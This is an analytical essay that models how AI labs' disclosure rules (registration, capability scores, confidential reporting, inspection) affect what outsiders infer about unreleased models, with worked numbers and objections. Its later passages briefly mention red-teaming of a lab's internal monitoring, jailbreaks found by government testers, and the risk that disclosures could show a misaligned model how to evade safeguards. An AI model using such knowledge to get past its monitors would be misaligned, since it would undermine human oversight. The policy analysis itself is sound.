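We can compare disclosure rules by combining the examples of labs with no model and labs with dangerous ones. Suppose there are 1,000 labs. 250 have no model, and outsiders expect an average quality of 0.5 from them. The other 750 have models spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and the best tenth, 75 models, are too dangerous to release. Each of the other labs with a model releases it if its quality is higher than outsiders' estimate for a silent lab.

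Without a disclosure rule, that estimate settles at about 0.41. The silent labs are the 250 with no model, the 75 with dangerous models and about 307 with weak ones. Their average quality is (250 × 0.5 + 75 × 0.95 + 307 × 0.205) / 632, or about 0.41, which matches the estimate. The table shows how this changes if every lab obeys the rule.

| Rule | Silent labs that outsiders can't tell apart | Estimate for a silent lab | Share with a dangerous model |
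|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 with no model, 307 weak, 75 dangerous | 0.41 | 12% |
| Register every model | 260 weak, 75 dangerous | 0.35 | 22% |
| Publish capability scores | None, since each model's quality is known | Its actual score | 100% of those still withheld, if danger is the only reason |
| Report in confidence to a regulator | The same as with no rule | 0.41 | 12% |
| Have an inspector verify the reason | 250 with no model, 250 weak | 0.33 | 0% |
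| Register every model and verify the reason | Only the very worst | 0 | 0% |

With registration, a lab that has a model can no longer pass as having none. Outsiders know which 250 labs have no model, so those labs no longer raise the estimate for the other silent labs. That estimate falls to 0.35, and about 47 labs with models just above that level release them. But 260 labs with weak models stay silent alongside the 75 with dangerous ones, because registration reveals only that a model exists, not whether it is weak or dangerous. If none of the models were dangerous, registration alone would be enough for full unraveling.

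A register also has to account for exploratory models, since a lab could list a failed flagship as one of 40 experiments. Early entries would help, especially if they recorded the computing budget and whether the lab intended to sell the model. The notice that labs give the EU can come early enough, but Article 52 doesn't require labs to state their intentions for the model.

Publishing capability scores would expose the weak models. A lab whose model scored 0.2 would no longer gain by hiding it and might as well sell it. In the example, only the dangerous models would still be withheld. But labs also keep strong models for their own research. If half of the top 75 were harmless models that labs were keeping from rivals, outsiders could see that all 75 were excellent but would have only a 50% chance of being right in calling any one of them dangerous. The rule also depends on honest scores,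 and a lab can test many times and publish the best result.

Confidential reporting does not by itself change what the public can infer from a lab's silence. A regulator that receives good reports can still prevent harm, and outsiders can learn something from its actions. If the regulator always announced when it had restricted a dangerous model, outsiders could conclude that other silent labs had weak models or none. But most existing duties on internal use involve no such announcement, so they leave the public in the same position as doctors when only the FDA knew about failed drug trials.

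An inspector who can examine the model and the lab's test results could state publicly why the lab is withholding it. The 75 labs with dangerous models would then no longer be mistaken for weak ones. Without them, the estimate for the remaining silent labs would drop to one-third, as in Dye's original example, and 57 more weak labs would release their models. The weak labs still silent could hide among the 250 labs that have no model. Registration would show which labs have no model, and the weak labs would then release theirs until only the one with the worst model stayed silent.

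Real inspectors would make mistakes. Suppose an inspector examined all 335 labs in the registration row, recognised every dangerous model and wrongly certified 5% of the weak ones, or 13, as dangerous. About 85% of certified labs would then have a dangerous model. A few more weak labs would probably stay silent in the hope of such an error, so the true figure would be a little lower.

The inspection would also have to be compulsory. A lab with a dangerous model might want investors to see the certificate but worry about how regulators would respond. If it could refuse the inspection, it might prefer to be mistaken for a weak lab. The inspector should also be able to confirm other reasons for withholding a model, such as a shortage of computers or a government order. Otherwise, a lab withholding a harmless model for one of those reasons would look weak.

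### Objections to compulsory disclosure

These rules are meant to expose weak labs, but they could also push a lab into releasing a dangerous model. Suppose a lab has a dangerous model of quality 0.92 and would lose 0.55 by releasing it, leaving a payoff of 0.37. With no disclosure rule, the lab would get 0.41 by staying silent, so it withholds the model. Registration cuts the payoff from silence to 0.35, so the lab now does better by releasing it.

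Verifying the lab's reason for withholding a model reverses this. If outsiders gave a model certified as dangerous even half credit (0.5), the lab would be better off withholding it than releasing it. But if investors gave almost no credit for a model the lab can't sell, only a rule against the release or a higher release cost would stop the lab from releasing it. The example is a reason not to introduce registration without verification.

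AI Futures Notes raises nearly the opposite worry, that safety rules will delay releases. It argues that delay widens the gap between a lab's internal models and its public ones, which leaves society less time to understand what AI can do and lets fewer people share in its power. The post lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules, which all attach duties to release, among the measures that could have this effect. It accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Though its author considered the catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models quite low, the author was far from confident about whether delay does more harm than good overall.

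The objection is strongest against rules that begin only at release, because a lab can postpone them by keeping its model in-house. Requiring disclosure once a lab uses a model internally would remove that advantage. Charnock and colleagues propose such disclosures, covering what a lab's internal models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards apply and who supervises them.

Compulsory disclosure may also discourage testing, as the drug example showed. California's quarterly summaries cover "any assessment" of internal risk, so a lab that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish their procedures for assessing and managing such risks, and to follow them. But each lab writes its own procedures and can promise very little. The fine is too small to deter a lab that has much to gain by skipping a test and little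 chance of being caught.

A fixed testing schedule would be harder to avoid. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs report scores on a few public benchmarks related to AI research whenever they make a major update to an internal model, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They acknowledge that the tests are difficult to run reliably and that the best models may soon reach the maximum score. The list of benchmarks would need frequent revision, and a regulator would need the power to add tests for new dangers without a new law.

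Labs can fairly object that disclosure reveals their plans to competitors and could show an intruder, or even a misaligned model that read it, how to get past their safeguards. To address this, Charnock and colleagues propose sharing sensitive details only with regulators and auditors, and making some facts public only after a short delay.

Disclosing that a model exists needs no such delay, since rivals already assume that the leading labs have unreleased models. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the existence of Model 2. In the same report, according to Axios, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It evidently decided it could publish both facts without revealing anything vital.

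Labs may also treat disclosure as a formality. SB 53's basic report must state a model's languages, output types and a way to contact the developer, none of which helps anyone judge the model's danger. Even the required summaries of risk assessments can be short and vague. Charnock and colleagues' questions are harder to answer with filler. They include what proportion of changes to a lab's training systems a human expert reviews, how long its models typically work without human direction, and whether the lab has tried to make a model fool the systems that monitor it.

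A lab could still give misleading answers, so access for outsiders matters more than a better form. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers have also found jailbreaks in unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which the companies then strengthened. The companies chose to let these testers in. A lab with something to hide could have refused, and no law now in force in California or due in New York would have required it to explain the refusal publicly.
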